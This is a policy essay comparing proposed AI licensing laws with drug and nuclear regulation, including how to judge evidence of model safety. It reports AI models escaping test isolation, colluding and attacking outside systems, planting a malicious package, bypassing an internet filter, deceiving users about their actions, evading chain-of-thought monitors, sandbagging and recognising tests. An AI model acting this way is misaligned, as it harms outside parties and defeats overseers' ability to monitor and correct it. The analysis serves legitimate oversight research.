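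Anthropic's draft bill, the AEGIS Act, would make a model harder to stop. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. To stop one, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that none of the incidents the leading developers have recently disclosed did that much harm, so the government would have to persuade a judge that something worse than any of them was imminent.

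Shakeel Hashim, a journalist at Transformer, criticised the draft for letting evaluators vouch for themselves and for making models harder to block than the FRONTIER Act would. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, warned that auditors without licences would compete to offer the easiest checks at the lowest price. Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on which state laws the bill would override, which it called "not precise enough", but that change would not shift the burden of proof.

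There is a reasonable case for going to a judge. An official shut down Anthropic's models with a letter in June, and a court would at least have asked to see the evidence. But a court case can be slow, and judges struck down most of the bans on asbestos and methylene chloride, though everyone agreed that both substances could kill.

### Bills closer to a licence

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over what it asked for, including the model's code and weights. Developers that released a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day. The bill does not require models to meet a safety standard, so a developer that complied could release a model that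 did badly in the tests. By Carpenter and Ezell's definition, this is not approval regulation, because the government would not use the results to decide whether a model can be released.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have their own draft, and another Senate bill would create an AI Safety Board with a limited period of access to models. That period does not by itself determine what happens if the board is still unsure after its 45 days of access.

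The licensing bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would require approval before deployment. It would also permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Developers would bear the burden of proof for ordinary frontier models, but no evidence would be enough to get a superintelligent model approved.

Casar was replying to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, which set out "an early outline" of legislation. Government agencies or testers they license would examine every frontier model for dangers such as loss of control and help with biological weapons. The government could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. HotAir, a conservative opinion site hostile to the plan, describes this power as "subject to a defined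 administrative process" (*Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, 2026). The government could also act if a model's abilities passed certain limits and its safeguards had not kept up.

The November outline is closer to what Anthropic asked for in June than to its October draft. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the June plan would have let an agency block or withdraw models, and that Amodei compared it to aircraft inspection. The October draft left the decision to a judge and required the risk to be imminent. The November outline drops both conditions. It would also let states pass stricter rules and keep developers liable for harm even if they had followed the law.

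The safeguards rule would amount to a licence for the most capable models if developers had to show that their safeguards were adequate. If the government had to show that they were inadequate, the rule would create a post-market regime with compulsory tests. Amodei's phrase "unacceptable risk" would fit either version.

### The answers side by side

| Law or proposal | If nobody acts | Who must prove what | Standard | Before whom | Type |
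|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (in force) | Release | Nobody | None for release | NSA runs the tests | Voluntary testing |
| Export directive on Fable and Mythos (lifted 30 June 2026) | Access stays off | In practice, Anthropic had to satisfy officials | None published | Commerce Department | Licensing in effect |
| White House accord (signed September 2026) | Release | Nobody | None enforceable | Company boards and auditors | Voluntary promises |
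| State laws (California in force, New York from January 2027, Illinois enacted) | Release | The state, that a developer broke its duties | Ordinary civil proof | State courts | Disclosure |
| EU AI Act (enforceable since August 2026) | Release | Developer, that it meets its duties; Commission, that a risk needs action | "Serious and substantiated concern" for ordering safeguards | Commission, then EU courts | Post-market, with compulsory testing |
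| China's rules for public services (in force) | No launch | Developer, that the service passes | Fixed pass marks, mostly for content | Cyberspace Administration | Licensing |
| Anthropic's draft | Release | Commerce, that the risk is imminent | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | Federal judge | Injunction |
| FRONTIER Act | Release, and orders expire | Commerce, that its order is justified | Imminent risk on a similar scale | Commerce hearing, then federal court | Injunction, with the order first |
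| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | No release until the developer joins the tests | Developer, that it has cooperated | No pass mark | Department of Energy | Compulsory testing |
| Sanders–Casar bill | No release | Developer, that it deserves approval | Approval, with superintelligence banned | Federal government | Licensing |
| Amodei's outline | Depends on the statute | Developer submits to tests; government finds the risk unacceptable | "Unacceptable risk" | Agency | Between injunction and licensing |

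Suppose a new model is very good at finding software flaws, and nobody can show whether it is safe to release. A serious attack with its help would do $5 billion of damage, and keeping the model off the market would cost $100 million if it turned out to be harmless. By the formula used earlier for the varnish, release is the better choice if the chance of an attack is below

100 / (100 + 5,000) ≈ 2%.

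One careful evaluator puts the chance at 5%, another at 0.05%, and neither can convince the other.

Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the model would probably stay off the market because the developer could not settle the question. The developer could release it under the executive order or the state laws, or, once the government had tested it, under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer could also release the model, but if the secretary believed the first evaluator, he or she might suspend it for 45 days and then try to defend the order at a hearing. The outcome would depend largely on whether a 5% chance counts as a "foreseeable and material" risk, since the bill gives no probability. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would face the same question before a judge, and the model would normally stay on sale until the judge ruled.

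When the government bears the burden of proof, its officials can also demand too much evidence before acting, as NRC staff apparently did with the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. A secretary of commerce who expected a court to scrutinize the evidence might similarly hesitate to act against a product with hundreds of millions of users.

### After the November elections

Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate in November 2026 and take over in January. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that federal legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans and that Democratic leaders now want a bill. In September the FRONTIER Act was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. That act and the Hawley–Blumenthal and Sanders–Casar bills will lapse unless Congress passes them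 before the session ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

The elections change who decides which bills get a hearing and a vote, but Trump can still veto them, and he has argued that strict rules would help China catch up. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so any bill that becomes law before 2029 will probably need either his agreement or many Republican votes. That favours the FRONTIER Act, which has sponsors from both parties, over Sanders and Casar's licensing bill.

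State laws could be the hardest part of a deal. The FRONTIER Act would override the parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws that deal with transparency, audits and incident reports, while Amodei now wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. The administration is already opposing state rules through a December 2025 executive order that, according to Ropes & Gray, told federal agencies to challenge them. Unless a court or Congress steps in first, New York's law takes effect on 1 January, two days before the new Congress meets.

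## What would be licensed, and at what stage

The American bills mostly restrict the "release" of a "model", and both words are hard to define. A drug company applies for approval of a molecule, and a power company applies for a licence to run a plant. But an AI developer keeps changing its models after it starts selling them, and uses them inside the company before anyone outside can. A licensing law would have to specify which versions need a licence and which step requires one.

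Carpenter and Ezell set out the conditions that have allowed approval regulation to work for drugs:

1. The regulator can identify the product.
2. The regulator can identify the firms that develop it.
3. Outsiders can see that a firm is developing or testing something.
4. Scientists have methods for finding and measuring the risk.
5. The authorities can detect and stop unapproved activity.

Some of these conditions depend on people outside the FDA. Health insurers, for example, usually pay only for listed drugs from recognised providers, so a company would struggle to sell an unapproved medicine in secret. Carpenter and Ezell think AI may not meet the conditions yet but could later, since drug regulation took most of a century to develop.

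### A product that keeps changing

The imatinib that leukaemia patients take today is the same compound that the FDA approved in 2001, so reviewers can pool data from thousands of patients. If every hospital had received a slightly different molecule, a clean safety record at one would be weak evidence about the others.

AI models change much more. A company can fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller set of data. It can also add scaffolding, software that lets the model use tools, plan or make many attempts at a task. Carpenter and Ezell point out that either can alter the risk, and that it is unclear when a modified model counts as a new one.

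Small changes to a model can make it unsafe. Qi and colleagues (2023) broke the guardrails of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a set of questions unrelated to code. A regulator who had approved the original models would have known little about how the modified versions behaved.

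A licence for only the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) would not cover other parts of the product that matter. Anthropic, for example, got the June export controls lifted partly by adding classifiers, which are separate programs.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal based on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, would have the regulator examine the model but not the applications that others build on it. But the licence would come with a deployment card listing the conditions under which the developer may offer the model, and any other deployment would be illegal. This is stricter than a drug's label, which doctors may depart from.

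### Which company applies

The company that applies to the FDA for a drug's approval, called the "sponsor", is responsible for the application and doesn't have to be the company that discovered the drug. An AI law could also make one company responsible, but lawmakers would have to choose between the developer and the companies that build the model into their products.

Suppose a hospital group buys access to a general model, connects it to patient records and uses it to decide who sees a doctor first. The hospital group has made the decisions that matter most to patients, but it probably knows little about how the developer trained the model. Carpenter and Ezell note that such companies often lack the expertise and access to test a model properly. But the developer can't test every product its customers might build. A law could make the developer responsible for the model's general abilities,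 such as hacking, and the hospital group responsible for using the model on patients.

The developers of the largest models are easier to identify, because training costs so much and uses data centres that are hard to hide. The scheme in *Certified Safe* would cover any model whose developer plans to use more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as California's law. This threshold exempts small companies, but it may become less useful as methods improve. By late 2023, a model with 7 billion parameters beat Gopher, a leading 2021 model with 280 billion, on a standard test of knowledge. Parameters are not a measure of computing, but the comparison shows how quickly a small model can catch up with a large one.

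### Where the danger starts

Regulators control a drug's first human trial and the loading of a reactor's fuel, even though both happen before anything is sold, because these steps could hurt trial volunteers and people living near the reactor.

For AI, the danger depends on what the model can reach. A developer usually starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. At this stage it normally can't act on anything, and the main worry is that someone will steal it. Later the developer often has the model practise tasks on computers and rewards it for succeeding. During this training the model may be able to affect systems outside the company, as it may when staff test it or use it for their own work.

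An attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026 showed that this danger is real. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried it out while taking a test of their hacking skills, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* the same month. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

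A regulator who examined models only before release would have had no role in this incident. The agents were working inside OpenAI, no customer was involved, and Hugging Face, unlike volunteers in a drug trial, had not agreed to take part. A licensing agency would also require tests of hacking skills, so a gate at release could lead to more of these tests without making them safer. A regulator could require a developer to show that its test environment is secure before it runs them. But OpenAI thought its agents were isolated, and an official who only read the test plan would probably have thought so too. To find the weakness, someone would have had to try to break out of the environment.

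Anthropic had similar problems. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that the company's Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 models and an internal model had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. Mythos 5 had put a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python code, and it ran on 15 systems.

On 20 September an agent that OpenAI was still training got around a filter on internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped the run. Nobody seems to have been hurt, but OpenAI did not yet have a finished model for a regulator to examine.

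A check before release is still useful, because millions of people, some of them criminals, only get access to a model once it goes on sale. But the check comes too late to prevent theft of the model or a break-in by it before release.

### A licence in stages

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described two kinds of licence. A deployment licence would work much like drug approval. The developer would have to show that it met safety standards before offering the model widely. A development licence would apply earlier, and might require the developer to protect the model from theft and assess the risks before it started training.

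They gave three reasons why a deployment licence might not be enough. Someone could steal or leak a model before release. Developers use models internally and test them with outside workers, so it is hard to say when deployment begins. And a developer might never sell a powerful model, but use it to make products it does sell. The incidents of 2026 added another reason, since the models themselves reached outside systems.

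Some other industries already work this way. In the United States, the builder of an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before flying it, and laboratories must register with the government before handling certain dangerous germs and toxins. Anderljung and colleagues thought that licensing AI models in 2023 might be excessive and would reserve it for models that could cause large-scale harm.

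*Certified Safe* turned the idea into a procedure, with an imaginary federal agency in charge:

1. The developer reports how much computing power it plans to use. Most projects fall below the threshold and need nothing more.
2. Before training, the developer describes the model, its safety measures and the security of its data centres. It also predicts how capable the model will be at several points during training. It can't start until the agency agrees.
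3. During training, the developer tests the model at those points and compares the results with its predictions. Meanwhile, the agency and the developer agree on what the finished model must show and on the tests that would show it.
4. After training, the developer runs the tests and makes its case. The agency repeats a sample of them without saying in advance which ones, and then decides whether the developer may deploy the model.
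5. After deployment, the developer reports incidents and keeps testing the model, and the agency can suspend or revoke the licence.

The predictions give the agency a reason to intervene early. If a model already matches the best in the world a third of the way through training, the agency can pause the run. Developers also have a reason to predict accurately, because they pay for unnecessary security if their forecast is too high and risk a pause if it is too low.

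The Hugging Face break-in would fall during testing, between the agency's approval of training and its decision on deployment. *Certified Safe* says dangerous experiments should take place in protected environments, so the agency would need to inspect the test environment as carefully as the data centre.

A developer could also secretly use a model internally without permission, a problem that *Certified Safe* lists among the hardest to solve. Companies that rent out computing power may notice a big training run, but a few hundred employees using a finished model would look much like any other customer's work.

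Amodei writes that Anthropic has long supported risk assessments for commercially released models. In June 2026 he asked for mandatory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His November outline would also require assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally. It would place evaluators inside companies with the same access as employees, which would make secret internal use much harder.

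| Stage | Anderljung and colleagues | *Certified Safe* | Amodei's outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Possible development licence | The agency must approve the training plan | Risk assessment, and the government can block training in some cases |
| Internal use | Possible development licence | Needs approval, with some lighter requirements | Risk assessment, and a wait before the model helps build its successors |
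| Release | Deployment licence | The agency must approve the model for stated uses | Mandatory tests, and the government can block release |

Under Amodei's outline, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones, a process called recursive self-improvement. If the company could go ahead once the time was up, the wait would work like the sixty-day clock in the 1938 drug law. Evaluators would have time to find a problem, but the company would not have to convince anyone that the model was safe.

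InfoCom reports that Anthropic plans to try its own waiting period of only 14 days. The company has also moved pretraining of its next model from November to January to better protect the weights and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said no security incident caused the delay.

Some critics think these stages would not slow the companies enough. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, told TechCrunch that the proposal would still let the industry get "dangerously close" to full recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams. Sanders and Casar's bill would pause advanced AI development until federal rules are in place. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to judging models one by one. They argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become, so companies could carry on as before "with a stamp of approval".

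In principle, a strict burden of proof answers this objection, because a developer that can't show its model is safe doesn't get approval. But an official might still hesitate to block a model that cost a billion dollars to train, just as Justice Douglas feared officials would with half-built reactors. That is a good reason to settle as much as possible before training, although nobody knows at that stage exactly what the model will be able to do.

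### Changing a model after approval

A regulator can't review every small change, but a company shouldn't be free to turn an approved product into a different one. Drug and reactor regulators have rules for which changes need approval, and a real update to ChatGPT is a good test of how those rules would work for AI.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people were using in ChatGPT. The update made the model so eager to please that it endorsed users' doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to reverse it three days later. The company wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, though some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured flattery.

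A reactor's owner can change the plant without NRC approval if the change passes the criteria in section 50.59 of the agency's regulations. The owner needs approval if, for example, the change would more than minimally increase the likelihood of an accident covered by the plant's safety analysis, or allow a type of accident the analysis did not consider. The owner keeps a record of its reasoning and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years.

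Under a rule like this, OpenAI would need approval before giving a model access to a web browser, since browsing can cause new types of accident. But the company would probably have released the flattering update without asking, because its tests had not found a problem. The rule also needs an existing safety analysis to compare each change with, and a general model may not have one that covers most of what could go wrong.

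Reactor owners can misjudge their own changes too. Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant and decided most of the design changes did not need prior approval. In January 2012 a tube in one of the nearly new generators leaked. Inspectors found tubes had been vibrating and wearing against each other, and the plant never ran again. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had missed chances to question the company's decision.

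For changes to how a company makes a drug, section 314.70 of the FDA's regulations sorts them by how much they could affect the product's quality:

- For a major change, such as a new formula, the company must wait for approval.
- For a moderate change, it usually notifies the FDA and can sell the changed product 30 days later unless the agency objects. It can make some moderate changes as soon as the FDA has the notice.
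- For a minor change, it only needs to mention it in its annual report.

After a change, a drug company can use chemical tests to check whether the drug still has the same identity, strength and purity, but no such test exists for an AI model. If every fine-tuned version counted as a major change, OpenAI would have needed approval for each of the five major updates it made to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If the updates counted as moderate changes, it would have had to wait 30 days each time, and might have had to show officials its testers' doubts.

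A drug company can usually add a stronger warning to a label without waiting for the FDA to approve the change, and this part of the rule would carry over easily. An AI developer that discovers a new way around its guardrails should likewise be able to block it the same day and report it afterwards.

The FDA has a third method for medical software that uses AI. Since December 2022, the law has allowed a company to submit a plan for future changes along with its application. The plan describes the changes, how the company will make and test them, and why their risks are acceptable. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application.

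The maker of a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans could get approval in advance to retrain it on images from new scanners, as long as it still finds at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of scans. Approving the test in advance suits software that changes often, and it is the closest of the three methods to what AI developers already do. But the stroke program has one job and one obvious measure of success. A plan for GPT-4o would have stopped the flattering update only if someone had thought to include a test for flattery, or had let the testers' doubts hold up the release.

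Under *Certified Safe*, a developer would tell the agency before fine-tuning a deployed model to fix a safety problem. If the change was significant, the developer would repeat a sample of the tests while the model stayed in use. That makes sense for urgent fixes, but the sample should include tests that seem unrelated to the change. In Betley and colleagues' experiment, testing only the model's coding would not have shown that it had started giving misaligned answers about other subjects.

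### What a developer can take back

OpenAI could reverse the GPT-4o update, and Anthropic could switch off Fable and Mythos within hours in June 2026, because the models ran on computers the companies controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights can remove the files from its website, but people who have already downloaded them can keep using and changing them. A rule for updates wouldn't work for such a model, since thousands of strangers could fine-tune it without telling anyone.

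The varnish formula can show how much this matters. Suppose that withdrawing a harmful model limits the loss to a share *s* of what it would otherwise have been. Release is then the better choice when

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *s* × *H*).

In the earlier example of a model that is good at finding software flaws, an attack would cost $5 billion and keeping a harmless model off the market would cost $100 million. With open weights, *s* is close to 1, and release makes sense only if the chance of an attack is below about 2%. If the developer hosts the model and can cut the loss to a tenth by withdrawing it, the limit rises to

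100 / (100 + 0.1 × 5,000) ≈ 17%.

The evaluator who put the chance at 5% could then accept a hosted release but not an open one. A regulator could reasonably demand stronger evidence for open weights, including tests without the guardrails, since users can cheaply remove them.

The one-tenth is only an assumption, and withdrawal would help much less if a single attack did all the damage before anyone noticed. Open weights also have advantages that the formula leaves out. Outside researchers can study the model closely, and its users can't lose access overnight as Anthropic's customers did.

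Even a hosted model can have effects that its developer can't undo by switching it off. Someone may have stolen the weights, or rivals may have trained their own models on its answers, a practice known as distillation. If the developer has used the model to write code or choose training data for its successor, its influence on the new model remains.

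## What evidence an AI developer could put forward

At whatever stage the law required a licence, the developer would have to submit evidence that could persuade a sceptical reviewer. Drug companies submit trial results, and reactor companies submit engineering calculations. AI developers mostly rely on tests of the model, and it is hard to know how much a good result on those tests proves.

### What trials and calculations take for granted

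In a controlled trial, researchers give a drug to a sample of people, compare them with similar people who don't take it, and infer what the drug will do to everyone else. The inference depends on assumptions that are much easier to meet with a pill than with an AI model:

1. The people in the trial resemble later patients. An AI developer can build tests out of records of real use, but a general model has no fixed group of users, and customers find new uses after release.
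2. The product stays the same. A model may get new tools or further training a month later.
3. Researchers can recognise the harm. A blood test shows liver damage, and a doctor can mark a chatbot's medical answers. But a model that leaves a hidden flaw in a long program may do harm that no reviewer notices.
4. Injuries are separate events. One patient's bad reaction to a drug doesn't make his neighbour's more likely. Copies of a model are identical, so they can fail together.
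5. The product doesn't react to the trial. A tablet dissolves the same way whether or not anyone is studying it. Patients do react, which is why researchers don't tell them whether they are getting the drug or a placebo. In a test of an AI model, the product itself may notice.

Reactor engineers can't run a trial of meltdowns, so they work out how a plant would behave from what they know about its parts. They rely on physical laws that hold even in untested conditions, so they can calculate, for example, the steam pressure in a containment building during an accident that has never happened. AI developers have no comparable laws for a model's behavior. They can estimate fairly well how much a model will improve at predicting the next word with more computing power, but they can't calculate from its parameters how it will respond to an unfamiliar request.

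Reactor engineers also list the ways the plant could fail and measure how often each pump or valve breaks. A model's parameters don't have separate functions that engineers could test one by one, and a model that can use a computer may combine steps that nobody thought to list. The software around a model, such as the filter that keeps it off the internet, is more like a reactor's equipment because engineers understand how it works and can inspect it.

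A capable model working on a task may try one route after another until it finds one that its developers forgot to close, whereas steam in a reactor does not search for weak points in the containment wall. A barrier's failure rate under ordinary conditions is therefore a poor guide to how well it will contain such a model.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has uses across the economy, that people disagree about its risks, and that its development is fast and hard to predict. Hatz replies that finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful.

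### Ten thousand clean tests

Suppose a developer runs a model through 10,000 test episodes, each a complete task from the first instruction to the end, and the model never misbehaves. By the rule of three from drug trials, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If customers then run a billion episodes, that limit allows up to

1,000,000,000 × 3 / 10,000 = 300,000

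cases of misbehaviour. The true number may be zero, but the tests can't distinguish zero from 300,000.

OpenAI has published a zero result of this kind. After the Hugging Face break-in, it built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in 0%. That is a big improvement, but if the test had 500 cases, for example, a result of zero would still be compatible with a true rate of 6 in 1,000.

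The calculation also assumes that the tests last as long as real tasks. If a model has up to a 3-in-10,000 chance of misbehaving in each hour of work, its chance over a full day is up to about 7 in 1,000. OpenAI ran into this problem with a model it had trained for long tasks. According to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited use inside the company revealed new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed, and the company paused access and then built tests from those failures. OpenAI found that improving the model's results on the new tests also made it behave more safely in real use, so tests can predict behaviour when they resemble the work closely enough.

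### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is in a test. Let *d* be the share of the *n* test episodes that the model recognises. If it behaves well in those whatever it would do elsewhere, they are no evidence about real use, and only *n*(1 − *d*) episodes count. The limit on the rate becomes

*p* ≈ 3 / (*n*(1 − *d*)).

For 10,000 clean tests and a billion real episodes, the results are:

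| Share of tests the model recognises | Tests that count | Highest rate still plausible | Cases in a billion episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 6 in 10,000 | 600,000 |
| 80% | 2,000 | 15 in 10,000 | 1.5 million |
| 99% | 100 | 3 in 100 | 30 million |

The formula is too harsh on a model that would behave the same way whether or not it recognised a test, but in most other respects it is too lenient. It treats the unrecognised tests as a random sample, but a model is probably most likely to recognise the tests that offer it an unusual temptation, which are the ones reviewers care about. The remaining 2,000 may be dull tasks on which any model would behave. They may also be variations on twenty scenarios, which would make them worth far fewer than 2,000 independent trials. Nobody knows *d* either, because researchers can count the times a model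 writes that it seems to be in a test, but it may also recognise tests without writing so.

In a joint study published in September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as hiding a broken rule or doing badly on a test on purpose. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But after the training, the model also wrote more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the model took fewer covert actions if the text suggested a test and more if it didn't. They couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

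Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, borrows two useful terms from social science. A measurement is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it captures what it is meant to. A model that recognises every test could score 100% a hundred times in a row, and that result would be reliable but not valid.

### Reading the model's reasoning

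Developers can also draw evidence from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many current models write out before they act. A second program can search this reasoning for signs of trouble, and can catch a written plan to cheat even when the result looks fine.

Monitoring a model's chain of thought got harder with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When researchers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes the model card as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. The commentary *Astra is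 hard to monitor* quotes a passage showing that the decline also appeared in OpenAI's standard tests, where nobody had asked the model to hide anything.

OpenAI argues that Astra is nonetheless better aligned. It cites a simulation using more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, in which Astra got about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol did. It also found no sign that Astra was concealing hidden reasoning in ordinary-looking text. But if the flags depend partly on the chain of thought, a model that writes less incriminating material there will get fewer flags even if it behaves no better. Monitors can also see the model's actions, so this probably doesn't explain the whole drop. A reviewer would want to know how much of the drop remains when monitors see only the actions.

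### The same flaw in every copy

If a drug harms one patient in 10,000, the injuries come a few at a time, and doctors may notice the first ones. A flaw in a model exists in every copy on the day of release. If a particular kind of request triggers the flaw, it can do so in any copy, and 300,000 cases could arrive in the same week. In OpenAI's hacking test, for example, about 700 of the 1,200 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

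Shared flaws also weaken safeguards that use one copy of a model to check another. Suppose a model hides a flaw in one program out of 100 and a second copy reviews all its work. The second copy has the same blind spots, and perhaps the same aims, so it may miss many of these flaws. If it misses half of them, one program in 200 will be released with a hidden flaw, compared with one in 10,000 if it missed only one flaw in 100. Two diesel generators with contaminated fuel pose the same problem, although they have much less in common than two copies of a model.

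Identical copies also have advantages. A drug company has to check that each batch matches the last, but an AI developer can test one copy of a model and apply the results to all of them. If it finds a flaw in a model it hosts itself, it can fix every copy at once.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

Tests do sometimes find problems before release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra in internal tests and sometimes didn't accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back.

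Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task gets difficult. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* reports that Jain considered the new model less lazy but thought it hadn't met the bar for staying in scope or telling users what it had done. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will look for the cause and use the same base model for later versions, with training that rewards the correct behaviour.

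Tests can catch a model that behaves badly without hiding it, and companies sometimes act on the results. But a clean score on one version is weak evidence about the next. Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had announced that Astra scored 0% on going beyond its target.

A failed test is also much stronger evidence than a passed one. Suppose reviewers think there is a 20% chance that a model is seriously misaligned. A misaligned model fails the tests 60% of the time, because it recognises some of them, and a sound model fails by accident 2% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is misaligned rises to

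(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.02) ≈ 88%.

If it passes, the chance falls only to

(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.98) ≈ 9%.

With tests like these, a reviewer could confidently reject a model that fails but would still have serious doubts about one that passes. Drug reviewers can trust a pass more, because a useless drug passes a single trial only about 2.5% of the time.

OpenAI judged GPT-6.1 Astra partly by comparing it with the previous model. Drug companies do the same when they test a medicine against an existing treatment, and statisticians know that small declines can add up under this method. If each new product may be up to 10% worse than the last, the rate of harm can nearly double after seven products, even if each one passes its comparison. OpenAI prevented such a decline in honesty by rejecting GPT-6.1 Astra, but it had released GPT-6 Astra even though that model's reasoning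 was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. A regulator would need some fixed limits as well as comparisons.

### Assuming the worst, as reactor engineers did

A nuclear engineer could fairly object that this sets too high a standard. The AEC licensed reactors before anyone knew how often their parts would fail, because companies could show that a plant would protect the public even if its largest pipe broke and one more safeguard failed. At Three Mile Island, the containment kept in nearly all the dangerous material after the core partly melted.

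The equivalent for AI would be to assume that the model is trying to do harm and ask whether the safeguards around it would stop it. Researchers call this approach AI control. In an experiment published in December 2023 by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, GPT-4 wrote programs and tried to slip in hidden flaws, and the researchers tried to catch them using a weaker model they trusted and a small amount of human checking. A developer could add the single-failure rule by switching off the most important safeguard and running the experiment again. The developer would not need to know how likely the model was to be hostile.

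This is probably the most useful thing AI developers could take from reactor licensing, but the comparison fails in two ways. Reactor engineers had an upper limit on the danger because they knew how much radioactive material the core contained and how much heat it could give off. Nobody knows the upper limit of what a new model could do, and a model that plays the attacker in a test may hold back, as Astra could without being detected. A reactor also does its work inside the containment, and only the electricity has to leave, whereas an AI model is useful only if its answers, programs and actions get out, and those can cause harm.

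### Safety cases

An AI developer could present a safety case, which combines test results, safeguards and assumptions in one argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the method spread in industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport after accidents in the 1960s to 1980s. Companies in these industries had shown that they followed design rules, which critics thought gave them little reason to examine the safety of the whole system. In a safety case, a company has to argue that the system itself is safe enough, and the system is presumed unsafe unless the argument is convincing.

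Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In their sketch of one for a chatbot, the developer must keep the chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in 10 million a year. By the rule of three, proving this directly would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event, so the developer instead argues that the model isn't capable enough to cause one even if it tries. Experts set limits on particular dangerous abilities, and tests show that the model stays below them. The developer also leaves a margin for a year of improvements in the software around the model, and has to write a new safety case once improvements have used it up.

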